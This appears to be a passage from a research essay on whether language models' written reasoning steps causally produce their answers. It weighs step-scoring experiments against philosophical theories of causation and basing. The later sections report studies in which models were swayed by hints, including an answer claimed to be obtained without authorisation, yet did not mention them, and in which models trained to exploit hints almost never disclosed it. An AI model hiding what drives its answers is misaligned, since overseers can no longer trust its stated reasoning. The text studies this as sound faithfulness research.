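Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, make the model answer immediately after the step they are scoring, so later steps play no part. Their True-Thinking Score takes account of the possibility that earlier steps make a step redundant. Let y be the model's answer after its full chain, s the step, s′ an altered version of it, C the earlier steps and C′ an altered version of those. Leaving out the question, which never changes, the score is

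½ × ( |p(y | C, s) − p(y | C, s′)| + |p(y | C′, s) − p(y | C′, s′)| ).

The third step of the bakery chain is "15 ÷ 3 = 5". With the earlier steps intact, the model's confidence in £10 might be 0.95 after the true step and 0.93 after an altered one, a difference of 0.02. With the numbers in the earlier steps also altered, it might be 0.60 after the true step and 0.10 after the altered one, a difference of 0.50. The step's score is the average of the two differences, here 0.26.

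Changing the step alone would have suggested that it had little effect on the answer. The larger difference shows that the step can lead the model to £10 when the earlier steps are wrong. But the earlier steps were right in the original chain, so this comparison doesn't show what effect the step had there.

Zhao and colleagues call steps that score at most 0.005 decorative. In the 2026 revision of their paper, about a third of the steps that Kimi-K2.6 wrote on MATH problems were decorative, as were nearly 60 per cent of those that Qwen3.6-35B wrote. Large effects were rare in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on AIME problems, where the average score was around 0.03 and only 6.4 per cent of steps scored above 0.3. High-scoring and low-scoring steps alternated within the same chain, though later steps tended to score higher.

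Low-scoring steps were mostly dispensable. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps in Nemotron3-Super-120B's chains and had the model answer from the rest, it kept most of its accuracy. Deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered accuracy. They also trained a smaller model on 300 of its own chains with half the steps removed. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88 per cent while its chains shrank from 732 to 488 tokens. This is a cut of one third, not the 66 per cent given in the paper's text, which is roughly the share that remained.

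The way the researchers alter steps limits what the score can show. On mathematics problems, they shift each number in a step by up to three, or delete the step if it has no numbers. Some scores therefore reflect a small error and others a missing step, so they are not strictly comparable. "Let me try another method" may score close to zero simply because the model must answer before it can try the other method. When the researchers alter the earlier steps, they change only the numbers, so an argument in words survives intact. For a set of common-sense questions, where numbers are rare, they had GPT-5 distort the steps instead.

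An early calculation can score low for the same reason. Suppose a weaker model cannot solve the bakery problem without writing out the remaining steps. It gives £10 a probability of 0.01 after both "5 × 8 = 40" and "5 × 8 = 42", so the step scores zero, even though the model may need it to reach £10 once it can write the rest. Steps after the commitment boundary can also score low, because the model already gives its answer a high probability. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the score may miss some causal routes, so calling every step below the threshold "decorative" is too strong.

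They have better evidence that models sometimes write a check containing the information required for the right answer but don't use it. They collected cases in which the earlier steps contained errors, the model then wrote a correct check with a low score, and it still gave the wrong answer. They compared the network's activity at high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added the average difference to its activity at the check. At best, this made the model give the right answer in about 51 per cent of the cases.

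### Redundant chains

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (April 2026), Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues changed one step at a time and kept all the others, including the later ones. They deleted the step, replaced it with "Let me think..." and dots, had another model paraphrase it, or replaced the network's activity at the step with its average activity when the same step appeared in unrelated chains. In the great majority of cases, none of these four changes meaningfully affected how often the model answered correctly. They attribute this to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from the other steps.

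The study covered only problems that the models could rarely or never solve without steps, so the answers depended on the chain as a whole. But they hardly ever depended on any single step. Adding up the effects of single steps would therefore give a total near zero, which would greatly understate the effect of the whole chain.

Nikankin and colleagues removed steps in groups. They first took out steps that gave the answer away, then found the shortest opening stretch of the chain from which the model could still answer. They then removed further steps from this stretch one after another, accepting a removal only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and could plausibly have written the remaining text. Across five models and two sets of mathematics problems, an average of 18 to 31 per cent of the opening stretch was enough.

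The order of removal came from a measure of each step's influence inside the network. Removing steps in random order did nearly as well, leaving 22 to 33 per cent of the steps. This suggests that many chains have no single set of essential steps, because a step that has to stay in one order of removal can be removed in another. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the steps by reading the chain, 31 to 43 per cent remained, which was worse than random removal, so the model can often do without steps that look essential to a reader.

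### Crediting the computation behind a step

Every score so far requires changing the text or the network's activity as it reads the text. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (October 2026), Li, Bai and colleagues proposed scoring the computation that produces a step separately from the step's wording. They object that if the model rewrites the later steps after a change, it can compensate for the change, and if the later steps are kept, they may still contain the information the change was meant to remove.

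They assume that a model that has read part of a chain already has some expectation of the next step, the reasoning after it and the answer. If the next step is important, the computation that produces it also shapes the expected reasoning and, through it, the answer. If the step is unimportant, that computation only produces the sentence, and the expected reasoning comes from the earlier text.

To tell these cases apart, Li and colleagues make the model partly unlearn the step. They retrain a copy so that it becomes less likely to write that step at that point, with a penalty for changing its behaviour on other chains. The original model and the copy then read the text up to the step, but not the step itself. Let h be that text, including the question, and let a be the answer that the original model would give at that point. The score is

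|log p(a | h) for the original model − log p(a | h) for the copy|,

averaged over the tokens of the answer.

The answer in this formula may differ from the model's final answer. In the truncation example, the model answered £20 to the bakery problem when it had no steps, so the score for its first step, "5 × 8 = 40", would measure a change in its confidence in £20.

Li and colleagues checked whether unlearning high-scoring steps did more general damage to the model than unlearning low-scoring ones. The two groups of unlearned copies were about equally accurate on 25 unrelated problems. Damage to related skills is harder to rule out, because a model that has partly unlearned 5 × 8 may also have become worse at other multiplications that the problem requires. Li and colleagues agree that the meaning of the score depends on how selective the unlearning is.

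They used the score to train models to write shorter chains. On six sets of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's average response length fell from 6,557 to 2,491 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 69.4 to 73.9 per cent. An existing method with the same kind of length penalty but no scores for steps reached 73.7 per cent with 4,233 tokens. In a smaller model, scoring steps by unlearning led to shorter responses with similar accuracy than scoring them by altering numbers, as Zhao and colleagues do. The score is evidently useful for finding steps that a model can learn to omit, though the model may have used those steps before the training.

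### Where the scores disagree

| Method | Change to the step | Later steps | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | The model writes something different | Rewritten | Sending the chain towards different answers |
| Resampling with the idea kept out | The model never returns to the idea | Rewritten | Different answers in chains without the idea |
| True-Thinking Score | Altered numbers, or deletion if there are none | Left out | Changing the immediate answer, whether earlier steps are sound or faulty |
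| Single-step edits | Deletion, filler, paraphrase or averaged activity | Kept | Supplying something the other steps do not |
| Interventional Step Credit | The model partly unlearns the step | Left out | Sharing computation with the answer expected at that point |

The decision to convert 66666 to decimal gets a high score from resampling because it put the model on a route to the right answer. It might count as decorative on the True-Thinking Score, since the model cannot yet give that answer if it has to reply immediately. It might also be unnecessary in the finished chain, because the model can still read the conversion itself if the decision is removed.

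Calculations tend to show the opposite pattern. Once the bakery chain includes a plan to count the rolls, the step "5 × 8 = 40" scores close to zero under resampling, because the model will multiply five by eight in nearly every continuation. Deleting the step from the finished chain may not change the answer either, because the next step, "40 − 25 = 15", still contains the 40. But if the model has to answer right after the multiplication and can do the remaining sums without writing them out, a false product may well change its answer, and the True-Thinking Score will be high.

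The scores also differ for a closing sentence such as "So the bags bring in £10". If the earlier numbers are wrong, the model may copy the £10 from this sentence, which raises the sentence's True-Thinking Score. Its resampling score is low because the chain would have reached the same conclusion anyway, as with "Therefore, the answer is no" in the hiring experiment.

The causal condition concerns the steps that a model actually wrote and the answer it actually gave. Resampling tests this only indirectly, because it measures how much a sentence changed the odds of an answer before the rest of the chain was written. Interventional Step Credit is even less direct. In Li and colleagues' causal diagrams, no arrow leads out of the written sentence, so a step could receive full credit even if the model never read it again. Editing the finished chain comes closest to testing the condition, but it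 is also the method most likely to miss a step's effect because of redundancy. A step can have supplied the 40 that the model used, yet deleting it may not change the answer.

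## When a step contributes although the answer does not depend on it

When changing a step changes the answer, experimenters infer that the step helped cause the answer. Inferring that a step did nothing because the answer stayed the same is less safe. Philosophers have long discussed cases in which one event causes another that would have happened anyway, and very similar cases occur in language models.

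### Causes that make no difference

David Lewis's 1973 theory is the best-known attempt to explain causation through counterfactuals, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). On this theory, one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Dependence is enough for causation but not required, because an event also counts as a cause if a chain of events connects it to the effect, each depending on the one before.

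Lewis uses chains of dependence to deal with pre-emption. Two assassins, A and B, aim at a dictator. A fires, and B does not fire because he sees A pull the trigger. The death does not depend on A's pulling the trigger, because B would have fired instead. But the bullet in mid-air depends on A's pulling the trigger, and the death depends on the bullet, since by then B has given up. No such chain connects B to the death.

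The chain does not help if the backup is still on its way when the effect occurs. In an example from Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Her rock shatters the bottle, even though the bottle would shatter whatever happened to her rock in flight, because Billy's is in the air too. If both rocks had hit at the same moment, the shattering would have been overdetermined. Lewis set such cases aside because he thought people had no clear judgement about them.

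### A model that can recall an answer and derive it

Suppose a user asks a model for the sum of a hexagon's angles, and the answer, 720 degrees, appeared often in its training data. The model writes "A hexagon splits into four triangles", "The angles of each triangle add up to 180 degrees" and "4 × 180 = 720", then answers 720. It gives the same answer when it is not allowed to write steps. If the model had not memorized the answer, it could have gotten 720 from the steps.

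At least three causal explanations fit these facts. The model may have recalled 720 without using the steps. It may have derived 720 from the steps, with recall available as a backup, which is pre-emption. Or recall and the steps may both have produced the answer, when either would have been enough alone, which is overdetermination.

The model answers 720 in all three stories, wherever the experimenter cuts the chain. The no-steps baseline shows that the model can recall the answer without the steps, but it doesn't show that the model relied on recall when it had them.

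An experimenter can learn more by putting an error into the steps. Lewis's later theory, from 2000, explains causation as influence, where changes in whether, when or how one event happens bring changes in the other. In one of his examples, a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance", and the soldiers obey the major because he has the higher rank. If the major had shouted something else, they would have done something else, but a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing. An experimenter can similarly change the steps to "five triangles" and "5 × 180 = 900". If the model then answers 900, it has followed the text over its memory, which makes it more likely that the text also determined the original answer. But the text and memory agreed in the original run, so both may have contributed. If the model still answers 720, it may have followed its memory over the text, or it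 may have read the steps and corrected the error.

Critics of Lewis object that his account of causation as influence counts too many things as causes. Rain in December that delays a forest fire from January to February influences the fire, but most people would not call it a cause. A remark in a chain of thought that slightly lowers the model's confidence in an answer it gives anyway is a similar case.

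Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies these distinctions to neural networks. When researchers switch off an attention head, one of the units that carry information between positions in the text, another head sometimes performs its function instead. Mueller counts this as pre-emption. When the paper was written, nobody had confirmed a case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Mueller expects that several causes of one effect will usually add up, so each makes a measurable contribution.

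Experimenters can sometimes detect overdetermination by measuring the raw scores behind the answer. Suppose a model answers 720, and the score for 720 is 8 higher than that of its only rival, with recall and the stated steps contributing 4 each. Removing the steps halves the lead, but the probability of 720 falls only from 0.9997 to 0.98, so the answer stays the same. This method would not reveal pre-emption if the backup that takes over when the steps are removed fully restored the score.

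### Mackie's sufficient conditions

J. L. Mackie proposed in 1965 that a cause is typically a necessary part of a condition that is sufficient for the effect, even if the effect could have happened another way. In his example, a short circuit sets a house on fire. Together with other circumstances, such as flammable material nearby, the short circuit was enough to start the fire. Neither the short circuit nor those other circumstances would have been enough alone, though something else could have started a fire.

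In the hexagon case, the written steps and the model's ability to read them are together sufficient for the answer 720, but the ability alone is not. The steps therefore count as a cause, even though removing them doesn't change the answer. The stored fact counts as a cause for the same reason, and both count as causes in all three stories, including the one in which the steps played no part in producing the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a known problem for theories that define causes as parts of sufficient conditions, since they also count pre-empted backups as causes. Mackie guarded against it by requiring that no other sufficient condition be present, but under that requirement neither the steps nor the stored fact would be a cause. Zhao and colleagues' True-Thinking Score has a similar weakness, because it credits a step for what it could do if the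 earlier steps were faulty.

### Switching off the other causes

Christopher Hitchcock, James Woodward, and Joseph Halpern with Judea Pearl proposed much the same remedy for pre-emption. They hold everything outside the suspected cause's route to the effect at its actual value, then remove the suspected cause. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If that stays fixed and Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not a cause, because the bottle still breaks without it when the hit from Suzy's rock is held fixed.

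The test holds fixed whether the recalled 720 reached the model's answer, then removes the steps. Under pre-emption, the recalled value did not reach the answer, so nothing would have produced 720 without the steps, and the test correctly counts them as a cause. If the steps were idle, the recalled value did reach the answer, so removing the steps changes nothing, and the test correctly counts them as making no contribution. Under overdetermination, the steps contributed, but the recalled value was also enough to produce the answer. Removing the steps therefore changes nothing, and the test misses their contribution.

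Hitchcock handles overdetermination by also letting the other routes take values they did not actually have. The experimenter can then switch recall off before removing the steps, and the steps count as a cause. But idle steps would also pass this looser test, because the model could have used them. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) finds an anomaly in how Halpern and Pearl's version distinguishes the two kinds of case.

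The strict test also requires the experimenter to know whether the recalled value reached the answer, which is the point in dispute. It can give strange results too. In one counterexample, an assassin poisons a king's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote that is lethal without the poison. With the antidote held fixed, the king would die without the poison, so the test counts the poisoning as a cause of his survival.

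A chain of thought can have the same structure. Suppose it begins "A hexagon splits into five triangles", continues "That is one too many", and ends with an angle sum of 720 degrees. If the experimenter changes "five" to "four" and keeps the next sentence, the model may arrive at three triangles and 540 degrees. The test therefore counts the mistake as a cause of the right answer. This verdict is easier to accept than the one about the king, because the model did reach four by correcting five.

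### Production and dependence

Hall argued in "Two Concepts of Causation" (2004) that people use "cause" for two different relations, dependence and production. In production, one event brings about another through a connected process, as when a thrown rock breaks a bottle.

Dependence can also occur without production. Suppose billiard ball A is about to hit ball B and stop it from reaching ball C, but ball D knocks A away. B's later collision with C depends on D hitting A, although no process connects the two collisions. Similarly, the step "The question is about a hexagon, not the pentagon in the example" might stop a model from answering 540. The answer 720 would then depend on this step, although the step would supply no part of the calculation.

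The causal condition requires the premises to *produce* the conclusion, and ordinary judgements about reasoning support this wording. Boghossian's man infers from last night's rain that the streets are wet. Suppose he is standing at a window and would have looked out a moment later if he had not made the inference. He would have formed the same belief anyway, so his belief does not depend on his premises, but he still inferred it from them. The causal condition therefore does not require counterfactual dependence. A model that takes 720 from its steps meets the condition even if it would have given the same answer without them.

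A defender of dependence could reply that a belief formed a moment later, by looking, would have been a different event. Lewis considered this reply and rejected it because it counts too many things as causes. If a victim's dinner makes a poison work more slowly, the exact time and manner of death depend on the dinner, but the dinner does not cause the death.

Testing whether a step helped produce an answer is harder than testing whether the answer depends on it. A network can pass some information to the answer from almost any earlier token, so if any connection counted, nearly every step would be a cause. Mueller considers a theory on which a cause transfers a conserved quantity to its effect, but leaves open what that quantity would be in the kind of network that language models use. Mueller therefore recommends keeping counterfactual tests but adding more kinds, such as removing several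 components together or activating an inactive one.

Another idea of Lewis's, quasi-dependence, suggests a comparison. If Billy had been absent and Suzy had thrown in the same way, the shattering would have depended on her throw. The process from her throw to the shattering is the same in both cases, so if it is causal in one, it is causal in the other. An experimenter could make a similar comparison by asking the model about a polygon with 37 sides, whose angles add up to 35 × 180 = 6,300 degrees, a total the model is unlikely to have memorised. If that answer depends on the stated steps, and the model's internal activity follows the same route when it answers about the hexagon, then the steps about the hexagon probably contributed to that answer too. The experimenter must check the internal activity because the model might work through the steps for 37 sides but recall the total for a hexagon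 from memory. Lewis later gave up quasi-dependence, partly because it does not fit cases like the billiard balls, but those cases do not involve production.

The table shows whether each test would count the written steps about the hexagon as a cause of the answer.

| Test | Steps idle | Pre-emption by the steps | Overdetermination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the steps | No | No | No |
| Ask whether the steps belong to a sufficient condition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
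| Hold recall as it actually was, then remove the steps | No | Yes | No |
| Switch recall off, then remove the steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ask whether the steps helped to produce the answer | No | Yes | Yes |

Only production gives the right verdict in all three columns, but it is also the only one of these tests with no agreed procedure.

### McCain on beliefs with more than one cause

Epistemologists face the same problem with beliefs that a person holds for two reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on basing compares such a belief to a table with four corner legs and one in the centre. The corner legs alone would hold the table up, as would the centre leg alone. If either of two reasons would have been enough to cause a belief, the belief is normally based on both.

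On McCain's account, a belief is based on a set of reasons only if each reason is a direct and actual cause of the belief, and the reasons together are enough to sustain it with its other direct causes switched off. McCain sets redundant causes aside before asking whether a reason makes a difference, so two reasons that are each sufficient can both qualify. If the answer about the hexagon is overdetermined, it is therefore based on both the steps and the stored fact. If the steps played no part in producing the answer, they would still be enough to sustain it with recall switched off, but they would not be an actual cause. An experiment that switches recall off can therefore test whether the steps are sufficient, but not whether they were an actual cause.

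As in Sally's case, the requirement of directness excludes early steps. If the model gets its answer from "4 × 180 = 720", then "A hexagon splits into four triangles" is not one of its reasons. The early steps still matter on McCain's view, because a belief based on other beliefs is well founded only if those beliefs are too. But a model may differ from Sally, because it still has access to its early steps when it answers, so an early step might affect the answer directly. Nikankin and colleagues seldom found such effects when they changed one step and kept the rest, though redundancy could have hidden them.

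Flowerree argues in *Infection and Directness in the Interventionist Account of the Basing Relation* that McCain's requirement would mean no belief is based on evidence. A person can have good evidence for a claim without believing it, so some further state must come between the evidence and the belief, such as the claim seeming true to them. Once that state is fixed, changing the evidence does not change the belief. McCain himself says that faulty wiring does not directly cause a fire if it acts only by producing a spark, and Flowerree applies the same reasoning to evidence.

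In *Symposium Introduction*, Syndicate's symposium on his 2014 book, McCain replied that the intermediate state can itself be evidence. For example, a visual experience of a tree can directly cause the belief that there is a tree. Flowerree answered that these states would then displace all other evidence. McCain accepted that only direct causes matter for basing, as he already held for chains of reasoning.

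The objection is stronger for language models. The information in a step passes through many layers of the network before it affects the answer, and if a researcher holds the last layer fixed, changing a step has no effect on it. Whether a step is a direct cause therefore depends on how much detail the researcher includes in the causal graph, so directness is a poor requirement for written steps. The causal condition should allow indirect causes.

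Flowerree also objects that McCain's conditions are not sufficient. In the example, lightning strikes Ann and causes a lottery ticket to appear at her feet. The strike also makes her believe that the ticket is there and that, if it is, the lottery is rigged in her favour. She infers that the lottery is rigged. Flowerree thinks this belief meets McCain's conditions but is not justified. McCain replies that Ann had no reason to accept the conditional, so her evidence never supported the conclusion. Either way, the case does not count against the causal condition, because Ann did reason, although from a premise she should not have accepted.

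In another case, an employer called Chet correctly judges that Trayvon's job application is poor, but he would have judged it differently under a white-sounding name. McCain says that if someone removed Chet's bias and kept his evidence fixed, Chet would not hold the belief, so the belief fails the last condition. Flowerree replies that the bias is the way Chet's one belief-forming mechanism sometimes works, so no one could set it to zero as a separate cause. McCain doubts this, but adds that one could change the name on the application instead. That test gives the right verdict about Chet but is more complicated than setting the other causes to zero. Recall in a language model raises the same difficulty, because the parameters that store 720 may also help the model to read its steps.

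### Making a model unlearn its steps

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to switching off a backup in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. They changed the model's parameters because, they argue, when a test changes only the text, the model may recover the missing information from its parameters.

The researchers used four small models from the Llama, Mistral and Phi families and about 230 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets. Two sets covered school science, one covered sports, and the fourth had questions such as whether Eminem would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model first wrote a chain of thought. For each step, the researchers then retrained a separate copy of the model for five rounds to make that sentence less likely. They changed only a part of the network that earlier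 research had linked to stored facts, and they targeted only content words, such as nouns and numbers, so that the copy would keep its general ability to write out reasoning. They then asked each copy to answer without writing any steps.

Unlearning lowered the probability of the targeted step by 19 to 72 per cent on average, depending on the model and the question set. After unlearning, the models kept about 95 to 99 per cent of their answers to 20 other questions from the same set, and their accuracy on MMLU hardly changed.

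Tutek and colleagues found that unlearning at least one step changed the answer in 22 to 71 per cent of cases. Putting mistakes into the written steps instead changed it in 16 to 65 per cent. Unlearning had the larger effect in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, and they conclude that changing only the text may underestimate faithfulness.

The figures for whole chains make the effect look larger than it was for a typical step. A chain had about eight steps, so the answer had about eight chances to change. If general damage from each round of unlearning changed 3 per cent of answers, eight independent rounds would change 22 per cent. The results for single steps are better evidence. Unlearning one step changed the answer in 8 to 32 per cent of cases, compared with at most about 5 per cent on the other questions.

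The more strongly the researchers suppressed the steps through unlearning, the more often the answers changed, with a correlation of about 0.93. They take this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful. But stronger unlearning also did more general damage. In one trial, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed its answer on 80 per cent of the sports questions and kept only 58 per cent of its answers to the other questions.

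There is better evidence that unlearning affected more than the choice of answer. For cases where the copy's answer had changed both with and without steps, the researchers had GPT-4o mini compare the copy's new chain with the original. The two chains supported different answers in 67 to 94 per cent of these cases. However, the effect of unlearning a step correlated only weakly (0.15) with how well human raters thought the step supported the answer.

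When a model's answer does not change after unlearning, Tutek and colleagues see three possible explanations. The unlearning may have missed the reasoning the model used, the model may have had several valid routes to the answer, or the stated steps may not have reflected its reasoning at all. They therefore treat their figures as a lower bound on faithfulness.

A more serious limit for the causal condition is that the copy answers without any steps. The test also covers only questions to which the original model gave the same answer with and without steps, a restriction that Zaman and Srivastava repeat when they reuse the test. Tutek and colleagues say that one can be confident that the model reasons in the same way both times only in these cases. But matching answers do not show that the reasoning is the same, since the model answers 720 with and without steps in all three stories about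 the hexagon.

The experiment shows that a model's answer without steps often draws on the knowledge its steps express. If unlearning "A hexagon splits into four triangles" made the model stop answering 720, the model had probably been deriving the answer internally rather than recalling it as a bare fact. The written sentence could still have had no effect on the answer.

An experimenter who wanted to switch off recall in the hexagon case would have to make the model unlearn the answer, check that it no longer answers 720 without steps, and then give it the original steps. This may be difficult because arithmetic is harder to unlearn than facts, which is one reason Tutek and colleagues chose verbal questions. If the model then answered 720, the steps would be sufficient without recall, as McCain's last condition requires. The experimenter would still have to trace what happened inside the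 network before the unlearning to find out whether the steps had produced the original answer.

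## When the answer depends on a step in the wrong way

A step can contribute to an answer that does not depend on it, but an answer can also depend on a step that the model did not reason from. Philosophers first encountered this second problem when studying beliefs and the reasons that cause them.

### Deviant causal chains

The usual example comes from Alvin Plantinga and is quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A man suddenly sees Sylvia and believes that he sees her. This belief rattles him, so he drops his cup of tea and scalds his leg. He then believes that his leg hurts. If he had not believed that he saw Sylvia, he would not have dropped the cup or believed that his leg hurt. The second belief depends on the first, but he did not infer it from the first.

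McCain rules the case out by requiring direct causes, but even a direct cause need not be a reason, as the case of the depressive showed. In *Believing For a Reason*, Turri describes a man called Wilt, who has a random fault in his brain. Because of the fault, Wilt's belief that the lettuce has wilted causes him to believe that the Patriots will win twelve games this season, with no other mental state in between. His belief about the lettuce is still not his reason for believing that the Patriots will win twelve games.

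Bondy and Carter, in *The Basing Relation and the Impossibility of the Debasing Demon*, find it unsatisfactory to say only that a reason must cause a belief in a non-deviant way. They compare this to defining knowledge as non-accidentally true belief, which can guide a theory but is not itself a theory.

### Turri's repair

Turri proposes that a person believes something for a reason if and only if the reason causes the belief in a way that manifests at least one of the person's cognitive traits. A cognitive trait is a habit of forming or keeping beliefs in certain circumstances. Examples include trusting one's senses, trusting what others say, and reasoning in certain patterns, some of them fallacious.

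Turri explains "manifests" with examples rather than a definition. When a microwave oven heats a cup of water until it boils, the boiling manifests the oven's power to boil water. If the oven's wiring catches fire and the fire boils the water, the oven still causes the boiling, but the boiling does not manifest that power.

The man with the tea does have a habit of believing his leg hurts when he feels pain in it, and this habit operates at the end of the chain. Turri replies that the whole connection, from the belief about Sylvia to the belief about the leg, must manifest a habit, but the man has no habit of treating Sylvia's presence as a sign that he is in pain.

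This account extends to things without minds. In its general version, a system causes a result non-deviantly when causing it manifests the stable features that let the system produce such results in a normal environment. A coffee machine that catches fire and happens to brew a perfect pot fails this condition. An experimenter could apply it to a language model without deciding whether the model has beliefs.

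Ru Ye offers a counterexample in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*. Joe runs whenever he believes he is late for class, and whenever he runs, he believes he is running. So he has a habit of believing he is running when he believes he is late, but he does not infer one belief from the other. Turri could object that the running happens outside Joe's mind. Ye thinks this objection would also exclude ordinary inferences, because they too pass through brain events that are not thoughts.

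### Ye's repair

On Ye's account, a belief is based on a reason when the reason causes the belief because the thinker believes that the reason supports it. Whether the causation is deviant therefore depends on why the reason causes the belief, not on the causal route from one to the other.

Ye explains the idea with Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. Pressing a mouse button triggers the movement of a cursor. The engineers who built the computer are a structuring cause of that movement, because they set up the conditions in which pressing the button has this effect. In reasoning, the premise is the trigger, and the belief about support is the structuring cause. Neither Joe nor the man with the tea has the required belief.

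Ye rejects the simpler view, on which the reason and the belief about support need only cause the conclusion jointly, because of another case. Someone thinks that the room is hot, and that this supports the conclusion that he is perspiring. The two thoughts excite him, the excitement makes him perspire, and he then notices that he is perspiring. Both thoughts caused his belief, but he did not reason his way to it.

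A slightly changed version of this case is also a problem for Ye's account. Suppose the man's belief that heat supports the conclusion has made him anxious about heat, so that the thought of a hot room now makes him perspire. The belief about support has then set up the connection between the thought and the conclusion, as Ye requires, but the man still believes he is perspiring only because he feels the sweat. Boghossian accepts a similar limit on the Taking Condition, saying in a footnote that it does not solve the problem of deviant chains because the taking must itself cause the conclusion in the right way.

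Ye's account also seems to require too much of young children. Ye replies that a belief about support need not be explicit and can be as simple as "if this, then that". Ye doubts that a two-year-old's beliefs are properly based on experience if the child has no such belief. In a language model, training is a structuring cause, because it makes the network respond to written steps as it does. It is much harder to establish whether training also gives the model anything like a belief about support.

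### Copying a stated answer

The last step of a chain of thought often states the answer. If the bakery chain ends "5 × 2 = 10" and an experimenter changes the 10 to 12, a model that copies the last number will answer £12. Its answer depends completely on that step, even though copying the number takes no reasoning. Any reasoning must have taken place earlier, when the model produced the 10.

Dependence on the last step therefore cannot distinguish a model that calculated the total from one that wrote sums for show and then put down a remembered answer. Turri's condition does not distinguish them either, because copying can be a stable habit.

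Copying is less of a problem when the model rewrites everything after a changed early step, as in Lanham and colleagues' corruption test. The model may still copy its answer from the new last step, but it must first carry the change through the calculation. Experiments that alter only the end of a chain, or keep an old conclusion in place, are much more vulnerable to this problem.

### Steps that work as cues

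A step can also change an answer through an association, as in the invented remark about Salzburg and its chocolates. Macar and colleagues found likely examples in their experiment on hiring for an IT job. They generated 500 chains of thought for each version of each résumé, grouped similar sentences, and measured how the chance of a "yes" changed after each kind of sentence.

Sentences that called the candidate overqualified pushed the model strongly towards "no", and an employer might regard overqualification as a reason to reject someone. But remarks unrelated to IT often lowered the chance of an interview too. One was that a candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish, which is no reason to reject someone for an IT job.

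On a more charitable reading, the remark shows that the model has found little relevant experience to mention. One could test this by replacing the remark with another irrelevant fact, such as that the candidate plays the piano. If the piano remark lowers the chance of an interview as much as the language remark did, the answer does not depend on what the sentence says about languages. If it has no effect, the model may be treating bilingualism as a point against the candidate, which would be a bad reason but could still be the model's reason.

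Turri and Ye would probably disagree about such a model. Turri says that if a man were disposed to trust a strange connection, such as one between Sylvia and pain, he would quite plausibly believe for that strange reason. Similarly, a model with a settled tendency to move from "bilingual" to "no" might be answering "no" for that reason. Ye would also require the model to take being bilingual as support for rejection.

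### Answers fixed by an unmentioned hint

Sometimes each step gives some support to the answer, but the model wrote those steps because something else had already biased it toward that answer. Turpin and colleagues introduced the experiment with hints in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers or an answer attributed to an authority. These features influenced the models' answers on a range of tasks, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

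In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reasoning models by adding six types of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA. The hints included an expert's opinion, an answer key hidden in the formatting, and a claim to have obtained the answer without authorisation. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answer only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. When models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

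Young repeated the experiment on twelve open models and 498 questions, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of these cases, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 per cent, almost double the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

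The measured rate depends on the scoring method. When the hint was the expert's opinion, a procedure that first searched for phrases such as "the professor said" gave a rate of 97.3 per cent, while a language model that judged whether the chain relied on the hint gave 53.9 per cent. A chain can mention a professor without admitting that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* also found unfaithful chains with naturally worded questions that contained no hints. Reasoning models produced fewer unfaithful chains than other models, but still produced some.

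These results show that the steps leave out an influence on the answer. They do not show that the steps had no effect, since part of an unmentioned hint's influence can pass through them. Zaman and Srivastava measured that part separately. Let Q and S be the original question and steps, Qₕ the question with the hint, Sₕ the steps written in response to it, and B the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = p(B | Qₕ, S) − p(B | Q, S)

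indirect effect = p(B | Q, Sₕ) − p(B | Q, S).

The indirect effect measures how much the new steps raise the probability of B when the model can no longer see the hint. With a professor's hint, this effect differed reliably from zero in all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect when the formatting gave the answer, but generally smaller when black squares marked the suggested option. In the larger Qwen-3-32B, steps written after the formatting hint made the hinted answer less likely.

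Copying could explain part of the indirect effect, because steps written in response to the hint may end by stating B. Zaman and Srivastava also selected the chains using a language model that was often wrong about whether a chain mentioned the hint, so some of the "silent" chains may have mentioned it.

The first objection applies less to Macar and colleagues' experiment with transplanted steps, because the effect built up gradually along the chain. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small decisions about what to recall and when to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30 per cent less often in their chains when the model had seen a hint.

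People reason like this too. A buyer who badly wants a house may look only for points in its favour and then infer from them that it is good value. Her wish led her to those points, and they led her to the conclusion. Similarly, an answer influenced by an unmentioned hint can still meet the causal condition, provided the hint's influence passes through the steps. This differs from the case of a buyer who would twist any new fact to fit the same conclusion. To find out whether a model does that, an experimenter has to change a premise and see whether and how the answer changes.

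### Answers that follow the changed premise

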